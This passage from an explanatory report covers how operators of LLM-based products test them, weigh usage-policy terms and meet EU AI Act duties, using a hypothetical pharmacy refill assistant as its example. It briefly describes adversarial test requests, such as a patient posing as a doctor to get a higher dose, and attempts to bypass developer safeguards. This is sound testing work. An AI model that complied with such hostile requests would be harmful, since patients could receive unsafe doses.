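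Two public databases collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database gives each incident a number and a short description, and links it to news reports. The case of Cursor's bot is Incident 1039. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels an event an incident if an AI system has caused harm, or a hazard if it plausibly could.

Entries in incident databases don't reliably identify the underlying model. The AI Incident Database can list a system's developer separately from the organisation that deployed it, and it also records the "implicated system". Its page *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* lists the bot itself under that heading. The description in *Anysphere AI Support Bot for Cursor Reportedly Invents Login Policy* names Anysphere and Sam but not the model that wrote the email, so someone searching for every failure of that model would miss this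 one.

The OECD's entry for MyCity, *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024), has the same weakness. Its summary is AI-generated, and its explanation for the label identifies the AI system as the MyCity chatbot, which is the operator's product. Both databases draw heavily on news coverage, so they usually lack the model's name when journalists couldn't identify it. A separate field for the model and its snapshot would show where this information is missing and let developers correct it, even if the field often had to read "unknown".

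Operators can use the databases to find kinds of failure they might not have thought to test for. After reading about Sam, for example, the pharmacy chain could ask its assistant about delivery rules that don't exist.

Incident databases are much less useful for comparing models. Suppose a database has entries for ten of the 2,000 products built on one model and five of the 200 built on another. The first model has twice as many entries, but a smaller share of its products appear (0.5% against 2.5%). Outsiders usually can't calculate these shares because developers don't publish how many products are built on each model. Even with those figures, the comparison would assume that journalists were equally likely to notice failures in both groups. Formal duties to report serious incidents, such as those in EU law, could reduce the dependence on press coverage.

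## How do operators test their applications, and how strong is the evidence?

Most operators that have described their testing rely on people to check the model's work, sometimes with help from a second model. This is a good way to find common mistakes before customers do. It is much weaker evidence that serious mistakes are rare, because showing that takes thousands of trials. Studies of operators' testing describe the methods but don't report how often the products failed.

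### Before launch

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes voluntary guidelines for testing products built on language models. According to its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), operators should identify the risks that matter and set a threshold for each before running tests, then use the results to decide whether the product is ready. The kit covers five risks: made-up or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts written to get around safeguards. Each operator chooses its own thresholds, since a medical diagnosis app needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service.

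Suppose the pharmacy chain turns these risks into a list of requirements. The assistant must not order the wrong medicine or strength, contradict the leaflet, reveal another patient's prescriptions, or miss symptoms that need urgent care. It should not refuse questions it ought to answer. The chain decides it can accept needless refusals in 3% of conversations, but no more than one wrong order in 10,000.

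Next, the chain needs test questions. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends testing with a representative set of inputs and with inputs from people trying to break the product. For the representative set, the chain draws 400 requests at random from last year's phone calls and website messages, removing names but keeping the spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences. Staff then write 100 hostile requests, such as one from a patient who claims to be a doctor and asks for a higher dose.

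The chain has to count the two sets separately, because the hostile set shows what to fix but not how often patients will get a bad answer.

Public test sets rarely fit an operator's product. IMDA recommends some for harmful content and common attacks, but none for data leaks, because leaks depend on what data the product can access.

The chain should test the whole product, with the same prompt, leaflet search, records and filters that patients will use, and a copy of the ordering system so that no tablets are sent out. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office, also separates system testing from model evaluation and recommends both.

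Two pharmacists then grade each conversation. They need the prescription and the leaflet in front of them.

Suppose nine of the 400 conversations fail. IMDA recommends testing the parts of a product when its overall results are disappointing. The chain does this and finds that its search returned the wrong leaflet in five of the nine. Rewriting the system prompt would not have fixed those five, so the chain repairs the search, changes the prompt to address the other four, and tests again.

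### What a clean run proves

If the next run has no failures in 400 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.75%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The chain expects 10,000 conversations a week once all its branches offer the assistant, so there could still be up to 75 failures a week. The table gives the bounds for a few other results.

| Failures in 400 tests | Observed rate | Highest plausible rate | Failures a week at that rate |
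|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.75% | 75 |
| 1 | 0.25% | 1.2% | About 120 |
| 4 | 1% | 2.3% | About 230 |

The chain could be satisfied with this result for needless refusals, since 0.75% is well below its limit of 3%. But only about a quarter of conversations lead to an order, so the 400 tests contain about 100 orders. The upper bound on the rate of wrong orders is therefore 3%, which is 300 times the chain's limit and too high to satisfy it.

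The chain could add a check and test that, instead of running 30,000 trial orders. Suppose its software compares every order with the patient's current prescription and catches all 300 deliberately wrong orders that staff enter. This shows with 95% confidence that the software misses at most 1% of wrong orders. If the assistant gets at most 3% of orders wrong, also with 95% confidence, and the software misses at most 1% of those, then at most 0.03% of orders, or 3 in 10,000, go wrong. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. The calculation also assumes that the software is as likely to catch the assistant's mistakes as the ones staff invented. An outdated prescription record breaks this assumption, because the assistant and the software would both accept the old dose.

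If the chain reruns the same 400 questions after each repair, the product can eventually pass them all and still fail on new ones. The last test therefore needs questions that nobody used while making the repairs.

Even with new questions each time, the chain can't keep testing new versions until a run finds no failures and then rely on that run alone. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.75% and the chain's changes don't affect it. One run of 400 questions has a 5% chance of finding no failures, but if the chain tests five versions, the chance that at least one run finds none is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. An operator that reports only the run without failures therefore claims more confidence than it has, and it should also report how many versions it tested.

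### When another model does the grading

Two pharmacists can grade 400 conversations, but not 10,000 a week. Many operators use a second language model as the grader, and its mistakes distort the count. Two numbers describe those mistakes. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of good conversations that the grader passes. The flagged conversations are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

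flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 3% of the chain's conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The true failure rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.01 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3%. Of 10,000 conversations, the grader flags 300, about 197 of them wrongly, and misses about 25 of the 128 real failures.

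The corrected failure rate depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. If the true specificity were 0.99, the same 3% flag rate would imply a failure rate of 2.5%. If it were 0.97, the failure rate would be zero and every flag would be a false alarm. To estimate a specificity of 0.98 to within one percentage point, the pharmacists would have to grade about 750 good conversations and compare their verdicts with the model's. Sensitivity matters much less here, since raising it from 0.67 to 0.89 lowers the estimate only from 1.5% to 1.1%.

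Operators can also have people review what the grader flags. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with teams that send answers to experts when the grader is unsure, and have experts check a random sample of the answers it is confident about. In the pharmacy example, staff would review the 300 flagged conversations and confirm 103 failures, then read a random 500 of the 9,700 that the grader passed. If they found one more failure, at most about 92 of the 9,700 would be failures. The total would be between 103 and 195, or roughly 1% to 2% of conversations, which is a narrower range than the correction formula gave.

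### After launch

A limited release lets the chain find problems while few patients are exposed to them. If two branches start with 400 conversations a week between them, a failure rate at the 0.75% bound would mean three failures a week, instead of 75 in a full release. Real patients will also ask things that nobody thought to include in the test set.

After that, staff can review a random sample of the logs. At 300 conversations a week, they would read 3,000 in ten weeks. If they find no failures, the bound falls to 0.1%, or ten failures a week once all the branches have joined. But the weeks can be combined only if the product stays the same. If the chain rewrote its prompt after week five, only the last 1,500 conversations would come from the current version, and the bound would be 0.2%.

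OpenAI also advises operators to give users an easy way to report problems, and to have a person monitor and answer the reports. Reports can come from any conversation, not just the sampled ones, but many patients won't notice a mistake or won't bother to report it. If the chain estimates from its sampled logs that there are 40 failures a week, and patients report eight, then patients are reporting about one in five. The chain could also watch for sudden rises in reports, though a more prominent report button would increase them too.

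Some failures take much longer to detect. One system Pan and colleagues studied handles insurance approvals, and its team learns of mistakes through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

### When the model changes

A newer model snapshot may be better on average but worse at a particular task, so operators can't assume that test results for the old snapshot apply to the new one. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed keep running old models alongside new ones because an upgrade can break an agent whose prompts and tests fit the old model's behavior.

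The operator first has to know that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access to examine what nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, disclose about changes to the models they serve.

| What the developer does | Developers, of 9 |
|---|---|
| Uses model names that include a version or date | 9 |
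| Publishes release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| Documents snapshots that operators can choose and keep | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each general model name currently points to | 2 |
| Flags changes that affect safety in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested in its safety evaluation | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served model is the one it evaluated | 0 |

The difference between a general name and a snapshot matters most to operators. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its API for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. An operator that tested "deepseek-chat" only in the first month would have evidence about a model its customers no longer use. Only three or four of the nine developers describe how the behaviour of individual models changes (Abraham and Bucknall give both numbers).

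Choosing a fixed snapshot solves most, but not all, of this problem. A developer can change the filters around a model, or how it routes requests, without changing the snapshot's name. Snapshots also have an end date. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until September.

Test results may also not carry over from one host to another. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so an operator that tests through one and launches on the other has tested a different set-up. Of the seven hosts Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Lower precision is cheaper to run but can change a model's answers. Another host, Replicate, labels each model version with a code calculated from its contents, so an operator can later confirm that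 it is using the version it tested. This guarantee is clearly possible, though a company that keeps its models private may not want to offer it.

Testing in the developer's chat product is a poor substitute for testing through the API, because none of the seven developers that offer both discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses. A manager who tries a few patient questions in ChatGPT may be testing a different version from the one the pharmacy chain will buy.

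Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure and don't claim to know how often developers make unannounced changes. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence for the scores. The audit is good evidence that operators often couldn't detect a change from public documents, but weak evidence about how much their failure rates change.

Suppose the chain's snapshot is about to be retired, and the chain runs the same 400 questions through it and its replacement. The old snapshot fails four questions and the new one fails nine. Both fail three of the same questions, so their results differ on seven, and the new snapshot fails six of those. If the snapshots were equally good, the new one would do at least this badly on those seven about 6% of the time. The chain would be right to worry, but 400 questions aren't enough to tell whether the new snapshot is worse. It would do better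 to write more questions of the kind that the new snapshot failed.

### What operators say they do

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms, gives one of the most detailed accounts of outside testing. AI Verify Foundation, which ran the pilot with its parent, IMDA, required the firms to test the whole application, not only the model. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the organisations included banks, a hospital and Changi Airport.

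Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of those were in beta or had only a limited group of users. Most of the testing therefore came after launch. Five applications served customers or citizens, and the other 12 served staff.

Inaccuracy was the most common risk, identified for 15 of the 17 applications, followed by breaches of regulations and unsafe content, identified for nine each. Testers simulated unusual situations for ten applications, wrote or collected application-specific test data for nine, attacked seven, and used public benchmarks for five. People judged the results for 14 applications. Language models were the next most common judges, though many participants warned that they need careful checking against human judgement.

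Some test methods gave stronger evidence than others. The testers of Changi General Hospital's tool for summarising medical reports used historical data. Most organisations had little historical data, so several made up realistic examples. For a road safety chatbot, a language model wrote the test questions from the same document that the chatbot answers from. This is quick, but the questions will tend to be ones the document answers, whereas the public will also ask about things it leaves out. Another firm started with 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced errors and missing values. This can expose weaknesses, but, as with rewordings, it is less informative about the failure rate than new queries would be.

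The pilot described in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* produced no failure rates. The organisers chose not to ask for the test results, probably because few companies would have joined if they had. The report therefore shows how experts test applications, but not what they found. A chapter on lessons describes the hard part as "knowing what tests to execute and how to interpret the results".

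OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes the pilot's successor, which began in July 2025 and again pairs organisations with testers. By 2026 it had taken in projects in recruitment, healthcare, education and law, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*.

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Of the 31 people who answered the question on evaluation, 74% used human checks, 52% used a model as grader and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method. With so few answers, sampling error alone means the true share using human checks could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

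Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test questions with known answers and relied on comparing versions with live users, on user feedback and on monitoring. The other five built their own sets, and teams in regulated fields needed months to collect and label the data. Without a fixed set, it is hard to tell whether a change has made a product better or worse. The pharmacy chain ran into this problem when its snapshot was retired.

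Many teams limit what a failure can do instead of measuring rare failures precisely. Of the 60 respondents who answered, 68% said that their agent takes ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. One team's agent can investigate faults in live systems and write reports, but it can't change anything. Such limits are sensible when nobody knows the failure rate. However, the failure rate these teams see is for the restricted agent, and it would probably rise if they removed the restrictions.

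Only 39% of the surveyed teams compared their agent with the software or staff it replaced, and 26% said that no meaningful comparison existed. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a failure rate is acceptable. For example, an assistant that gets 0.75% of refills wrong is an improvement if the pharmacy chain's phone line gets 2% wrong.

Pan and colleagues found many of their participants through their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They studied systems that had reached users, not projects that companies had abandoned. They don't regard their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

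Less experienced teams may test less. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models and surveyed 86 more. Some interviewees tested by picking a few questions at random and reading the answers. One complained that "there is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". Collecting users' feedback on safety had the lowest average score of the eight practices in the survey, and 12.8% of respondents never did it.

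Of those surveyed, 85% agreed that a lack of benchmarks and measures made safety work difficult, 83% blamed a shortage of staff, and 74% blamed a lack of money or time. These are the opinions of a small group, nearly half of whom had only one or two years' experience of deep learning. About 30% of the projects they described did not clearly involve language. Only 9% of respondents worked on systems whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage, so the survey doesn't show how a pharmacy or hospital would behave.

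### How much an operator's own results are worth

The operator has the best access to the evidence: its own conversations, the totals needed to calculate failure rates, and the corrections that pharmacists make at the counter. The pharmacy chain would learn more about its patients from a test with 400 real requests than the developer could from a million conversations in its own chat product.

The operator doesn't know how the developer trained the model. If a public benchmark was in the training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. Questions the operator writes itself are less likely to have been in that data. The operator also can't know about unusual behaviour triggered by a topic or phrase it didn't test.

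Operators' tests can also be biased because the people running them often want the product to launch. They choose which failures count, which questions to ask and when to stop, and usually nobody outside the company sees the results. Even an honest manager who has promised to deliver the assistant by spring will find it easier to believe that a failed test was badly written than that the product isn't ready.

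Outside testers reduce this conflict of interest. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a standard process in which outside assessors would interview everyone involved with a system and examine its data and test results. They argue that many organisations lack the staff or money to design such a process themselves. But outside assessors may not get access to important data. Kim and colleagues describe their results as early evidence. They have tried the process on only two systems, one that tags business documents and one that allocates housing assistance, and asked six experts to review it.

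Hiring an outside firm also doesn't guarantee an independent result. In the Singapore pilot, each organisation decided which risks mattered most to it, and the firms tested a selection of them. Participants suggested accrediting testing, which would help customers judge a tester's competence, but an operator could still request only the tests it expects its product to pass.

A few readily available details make an operator's claim easier to judge. For the pharmacy chain, these would be the model snapshot, how it drew the 400 questions, how many versions it tried before the run with no failures, who graded the answers and how often the grader was wrong. Readers could then calculate the 0.75% bound themselves instead of trusting the chain's opinion of its own product. Even operators whose contracts require testing have little reason to publish these details, because a company that admits to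 a possible 75 failures a week will look less safe than a competitor that publishes nothing.

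## What do usage policies and API terms require of operators?

OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit certain uses, require operators to involve a qualified person in some kinds of advice and decisions, and leave operators to judge whether the model's output suits their product. Neither company's published terms require an operator to measure how often its product fails. If a pharmacy chain's assistant orders the wrong tablets, for example, the terms don't require the chain to tell the model's developer.

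### Which documents bind an operator

An operator that buys access from a developer accepts a contract that requires it to follow the developer's usage policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's policy also covers customers who get Claude through a cloud company, so it would apply to the pharmacy chain on Bedrock, where Anthropic doesn't receive the conversations.

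Model developers' guides for programmers contain more about safety than the contracts do, but most of it is advice. OpenAI recommends in its guide that operators attack their own application to find weaknesses, have people review outputs wherever possible, and give users a way to report problems. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers to use the API in accordance with its documentation, which includes the guide. But because these steps are only recommendations, an operator that skips them probably isn't breaking the contract.

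OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that operators send a safety identifier with each request, a code that stands for one user without naming them. OpenAI wants the codes for detecting abuse, but they would also help with counting failures, because OpenAI could tell which requests came from the same person.

In a statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) distinguished restrictions on what commercial customers may do from safeguards in the model. A restriction works only if the operator follows it or OpenAI notices a violation. A safeguard in the model doesn't depend on the operator's goodwill, although an operator can accidentally weaken it through fine-tuning or added documents.

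### The main terms side by side

The table compares the usage policies and standard contracts of the two companies. OpenAI's contract terms come from the May 2025 version of its services agreement for business customers, which a version dated 1 January 2026 has replaced. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, the new version keeps the limit on liability and has similar grounds for suspension.

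| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice in fields such as medicine and law | A licensed professional must be appropriately involved if the advice requires a licence | A qualified person must review it before anyone relies on it |
| High-stakes decisions about people | No automation without human review | Qualified review, with some exceptions, and the person must know that AI was involved |
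| Telling users that they are talking to AI | No general duty | Required for chatbots and agents that deal with the public |
| Children | No age-inappropriate content, and parents must consent | Extra guidelines for products that serve minors |
| Checking outputs | The customer is solely responsible | The customer is responsible, and must warn users to check facts |
| Measuring a failure rate | No duty | No duty |
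| Reporting to the developer | Unauthorised access to the account or service | A compromised account or an attack on it |
| Grounds for suspension | Breach of the rules, legal requirement, security emergency | Breach of the rules, legal prohibition, attack or other risk to the service, sharply higher costs |
| Limit on most claims | What the customer paid in the past 12 months | The same |

Google has been stricter about some uses. An older version of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred operators from using Gemini in any product directed at under-18s or likely to attract them. In an earlier preview of the terms, Google also prohibited using the service to give medical advice. It told operators to lower its safety settings only where necessary, and reserved the right to review applications that did so. If the ban on medical advice still applied, the pharmacy chain could use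 Gemini to tell patients when a branch opens, but probably not whether ibuprofen is safe for them.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can attach licence conditions to them, but it can't cut off an operator's access. It would have to find out about a breach some other way and then pursue the operator.

### How the rules apply to the pharmacy chain

Anthropic lists 11 high-risk areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. In medicine, its requirements cover diagnosis and any recommendation to start, stop or change a drug, but not general information.

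The chain's assistant could therefore tell a patient what the leaflet says about ramipril and ibuprofen. If it also advised this patient to take ibuprofen, a pharmacist would probably have to review the answer first. The two replies might differ by only a few words, so the chain can't easily comply by telling the model to avoid advice. It could have a pharmacist approve every answer about combining drugs, but patients would then have to wait.

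The two companies' policies treat the refill order differently. Anthropic exempts uses in which the model carries out a decision a person has already made, which covers the refill because a doctor has already prescribed the tablets. OpenAI requires human review before a product automates high-stakes medical steps, including transactions that materially affect someone's safety. The refill order seems to qualify, though the pharmacist who checks the tablets at the counter may count as the reviewer.

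Suppose a doctor halves a patient's dose, but the pharmacy chain's records still show the old one, and the chain's AI assistant orders a refill at that dose. Anthropic's high-risk requirements apply to advice and decisions, and the assistant would be carrying out an existing prescription, so the wrong order might not violate Anthropic's policy. Many of the mistakes agents make come from acting on bad records.

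In a 2025 update, Anthropic limited these requirements to consumer-facing uses, but the current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. A tool that only staff see can now fall within the rules if its output is used to decide something about an individual.

Anthropic's disclosure rules let operators tell users they are dealing with AI without naming the model. That protects operators' commercial secrets but makes failures harder to trace. A patient who gets a wrong answer, or a journalist who finds one, may not know which developer to tell.

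### What operators have to tell the developer

Anthropic asks people to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs but does not require it. The reporting duty in its *Commercial Terms of Service* covers only compromised accounts and attacks. Customers must also answer reasonable requests for information that Anthropic makes to help enforce its usage policy. Anthropic could therefore ask the pharmacy chain whether a pharmacist reviews its advice, but it would have a weaker case for demanding a count of wrong refills that didn't violate the policy.

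The duty to evaluate outputs has no minimum standard. Neither company specifies how many cases an operator must test, how to choose them or what failure rate is too high. An operator could meet the duty by carefully grading a random sample, or a manager might try five questions and believe that was enough. An operator that tested badly might still be liable to its users, but the developer would have no test results to review.

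An operator can use the required human review to estimate a failure rate if it records the results. Suppose the chain's pharmacists review 1,000 draft answers in a month and correct 30. If they catch three-quarters of the bad drafts, there were 40 bad drafts, or 4%, and 10 bad answers still reached patients, or 1%. The chain would need a second pharmacist to recheck a sample to learn what share the first one catches. Anthropic requires the review, but it doesn't require the chain to count the corrections or share the count.

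Individual contracts may require more than the standard terms. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions to its rules after considering their safeguards and compliance commitments, and may attach written conditions. Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with government customers. A developer could use such a contract to require operators to report failures, but ordinary operators accept the standard terms.

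### Permission to test

OpenAI's usage policies ban getting around its safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing," a term they don't define. They permit model evaluation and benchmarking, and the guide encourages operators to attack their own applications. It seems reasonable to conclude that an operator may test its own product, but it's much less clear whether a consumer group may test somebody else's, as PIRG did with the talking bear.

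Anthropic prohibits deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards, including by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, unless it has given permission. The pharmacy chain wrote 100 hostile requests for its own tests. Most test the chain's instructions, but a few might also count as attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards. A cautious company lawyer could advise getting Anthropic's permission before running those few, which may be the most informative.

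Rules that protect developers from competitors can also affect testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers' terms restrict benchmarking or competitive use. Under OpenAI's current policy, the chain could use an OpenAI model to grade its conversations and count the failures, but it could not use those grades to train a model meant to replace OpenAI's. This restriction matters to operators because good and bad examples from production are useful training data for a cheaper model.

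### Who pays for a failure

Suppose the pharmacy chain pays a developer $2,000 a month, and a patient claims $500,000 over a wrong dose. The chain could normally recover at most $24,000 from the developer, and possibly nothing, because both contracts exclude indirect losses. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

The patient might sue the developer instead. In the May 2025 agreement, customers promised to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims related to their applications, and the 12-month limit did not apply to that promise. Anthropic's equivalent is narrower, covering claims about prohibited uses or about the inputs and other data a customer provides. The chain provides the prescription records and leaflets, so a claim over an outdated record could well be covered.

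Both developers' main promise to customers is to defend them against claims that the model's output infringes someone else's intellectual property. OpenAI withdraws this protection if the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use its relevant filtering or safety features. That gives operators a financial reason to leave the filters on, but only for copyright and similar claims. Neither company offers comparable protection to an operator whose assistant tells a patient the wrong dose, however thoroughly the operator tested it.

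These terms give the operator a strong reason to prevent failures, because it bears nearly all the cost, but much less reason to document them. A written record that 0.75% of refills might be wrong could help the chain fix its product, but a patient's lawyer could also use it against the chain.

### What developers give operators in return

OpenAI gives operators some help with safety through a free moderation service that screens text for harmful content. It also promises more useful feedback about abuse to operators that send safety identifiers. Its May 2025 agreement let customers request an independent auditor's report once a year, but the audits covered OpenAI's security, not the accuracy of its models.

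Operators get little information about how a model performs once people are using it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The subjects companies disclosed least about included training data, computing power, and the use and effects of models after release.

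Companies' behaviour changed less than the fall from 58 to 40 suggests. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions, added some on usage data and monitoring, and scored several companies for the first time. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Still, some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. IBM scored 95, and the three highest scorers all focus on business customers. Companies that buy models may be better able to demand information than people who use a free chatbot, but three companies are too few to establish this. The Index measures what a company publishes, so a high score doesn't mean its models fail less often.

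Because of this gap, the pharmacy chain can't look up how often a model gives wrong answers about medicines in other operators' products. It has to evaluate the output without knowing what others have found, and so will the next pharmacy to buy the same model.

### Two readings of the same terms

The developers have arguably put the duty in the right place. Only the chain has the prescription records, the leaflets and the pharmacists who can recognise a wrong dose, and it decides whether to launch. A developer that had to approve tests for millions of programmers' products would either delay all of them or approve them without looking closely.

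The other reading is that developers have passed safety work to companies that can't do it and that nobody checks. Gao and colleagues' survey suggested that many operators lack the staff for this work. Operators also can't see each other's failures.

In *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* (early 2024), the Center for American Progress, an American policy institute, criticized safety requirements for companies using developers' APIs as "almost nonexistent". It wanted developers to require content moderation, enforce their policies openly and let operators and users report problems. It also argued that the law should be able to hold both developers and operators responsible.

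Some of that criticism is out of date. The institute complained that Anthropic's policy was barely a page long, but the current one has detailed rules for each high-risk area. Most of the new rules cover what operators may do and who must review it. They still don't require operators to measure how often the reviewed product fails, so the critics are right about measurement.

The first reading is stronger for failures that depend on the operator's own records and staff. It is weaker for failures that come from the model itself, such as a tendency to invent policies, because every operator has to discover the same weakness separately. Even where the operator is the right party to do the testing, the case for not supervising it depends on someone noticing when it doesn't do the testing.

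### Evidence on enforcement

Until October 2022, operators had to wait for OpenAI's approval before they launched. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their applications and used automated and manual monitoring instead. Its 2026 policies require prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for ordinary applications built on them.

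Monitoring can catch a breach that is visible in the text. For example, the dating studio broke Anthropic's disclosure rule by instructing Claude never to reveal that it was automated. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's monitoring caught Kumma, the talking bear, before PIRG did.

A missing human reviewer is harder for the model developer to detect. The developer receives the same request whether or not a pharmacist reads each answer before the patient sees it. Under zero data retention the developer may not keep the request, and on Bedrock it doesn't receive one. The only practical checks are to ask the operator or to try the product.

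Anthropic may warn a customer it suspects of breaking its policy, or slow, suspend or end that customer's access, but its published totals of bans don't show how many, if any, were for lacking a human reviewer. A developer could publish how many high-risk operators it had asked for proof of human review, and how many could provide it.

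## How does the EU AI Act divide evaluation duties between model providers and deployers?

The EU AI Act requires developers to document and evaluate their models. A company that builds a product on one of those models has to test and monitor the product only if its use counts as high-risk. The pharmacy chain's refill assistant isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require anyone to find out how often it orders the wrong tablets. An emergency triage tool is high-risk, but even then nobody has to report the chain's failures to the model's developer.

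### Who counts as a provider or a deployer

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, from an AI system, which combines a model with the software that lets people use it. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider is anyone who develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, whether paid or free. The companies this reference calls developers are providers of general-purpose models.

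A company that builds a system on a model is a downstream provider. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* defines a deployer as an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

An operator can be a downstream provider, a deployer or both. The pharmacy chain built its assistant, put its own name on it and runs it for patients, so it is both. A software firm that sells a similar assistant to independent pharmacies is only a downstream provider, and the pharmacies are only deployers. The Act itself uses "operator" for everyone in the supply chain, including importers and distributors.

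### What the developer has to evaluate and hand over

Article 53 requires developers of nearly all general-purpose models to write technical documentation that includes their evaluation results, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers must also give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties.

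An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents of that second document, including the tasks the model is meant for, the usage policy, the maximum length of inputs and outputs, and the kind of data the developer trained it on. The list does not include evaluation results or failure rates. The pharmacy chain could argue that a known weakness with drug doses is a limitation it needs to understand, but it has no clear right to be told the failure rate. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence owe neither document unless the model poses systemic risk.

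The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, roughly the potential for large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. The developer must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents are those that lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

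The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories with systemic-risk models must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, including those to public health. In principle, the public health risks could include a dosing error that a model repeats in thousands of products, but the Code's detailed requirements are about catastrophes.

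The Code also asks signatories to make it easier for downstream providers and users to report serious incidents, by telling them which channels exist. This is the closest the EU's rules come to a route for reports from operators to developers. It obliges only the developers, so downstream providers and users may know where to send a report without having any duty to send one.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), codes of practice have "limited legal effect", and signing one does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. Developers may still rely on a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

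### When fine-tuning makes an operator a model provider

According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, an operator that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the rule of thumb is that a change is significant if it used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the operator can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

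The pharmacy chain is nowhere near either line. Suppose it fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 10,000 of its pharmacists' replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and goes through them three times. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token:

6 × 10^11 weights × (3 × 10^7) tokens = 1.8 × 10^19 operations

The threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk, some 180,000 times as much, and about 3.3 × 10^22 for other models, more than 1,800 times as much.

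Few operators are likely to modify a model enough to take on a provider's duties. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In early 2025, before the guidelines appeared, the AI Office indicated that it expected very few modifiers to be covered. Those that are covered owe documentation only for their own modification.

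A compute threshold is a reasonable way to find companies that are in effect building a new model, but it is a poor guide to failure rates, since small models became much less safe after brief training on school maths problems. System prompts, retrieved documents and tools use no training compute, so an operator can use them to change a model's behaviour substantially without approaching the threshold.

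### The refill assistant under the Act

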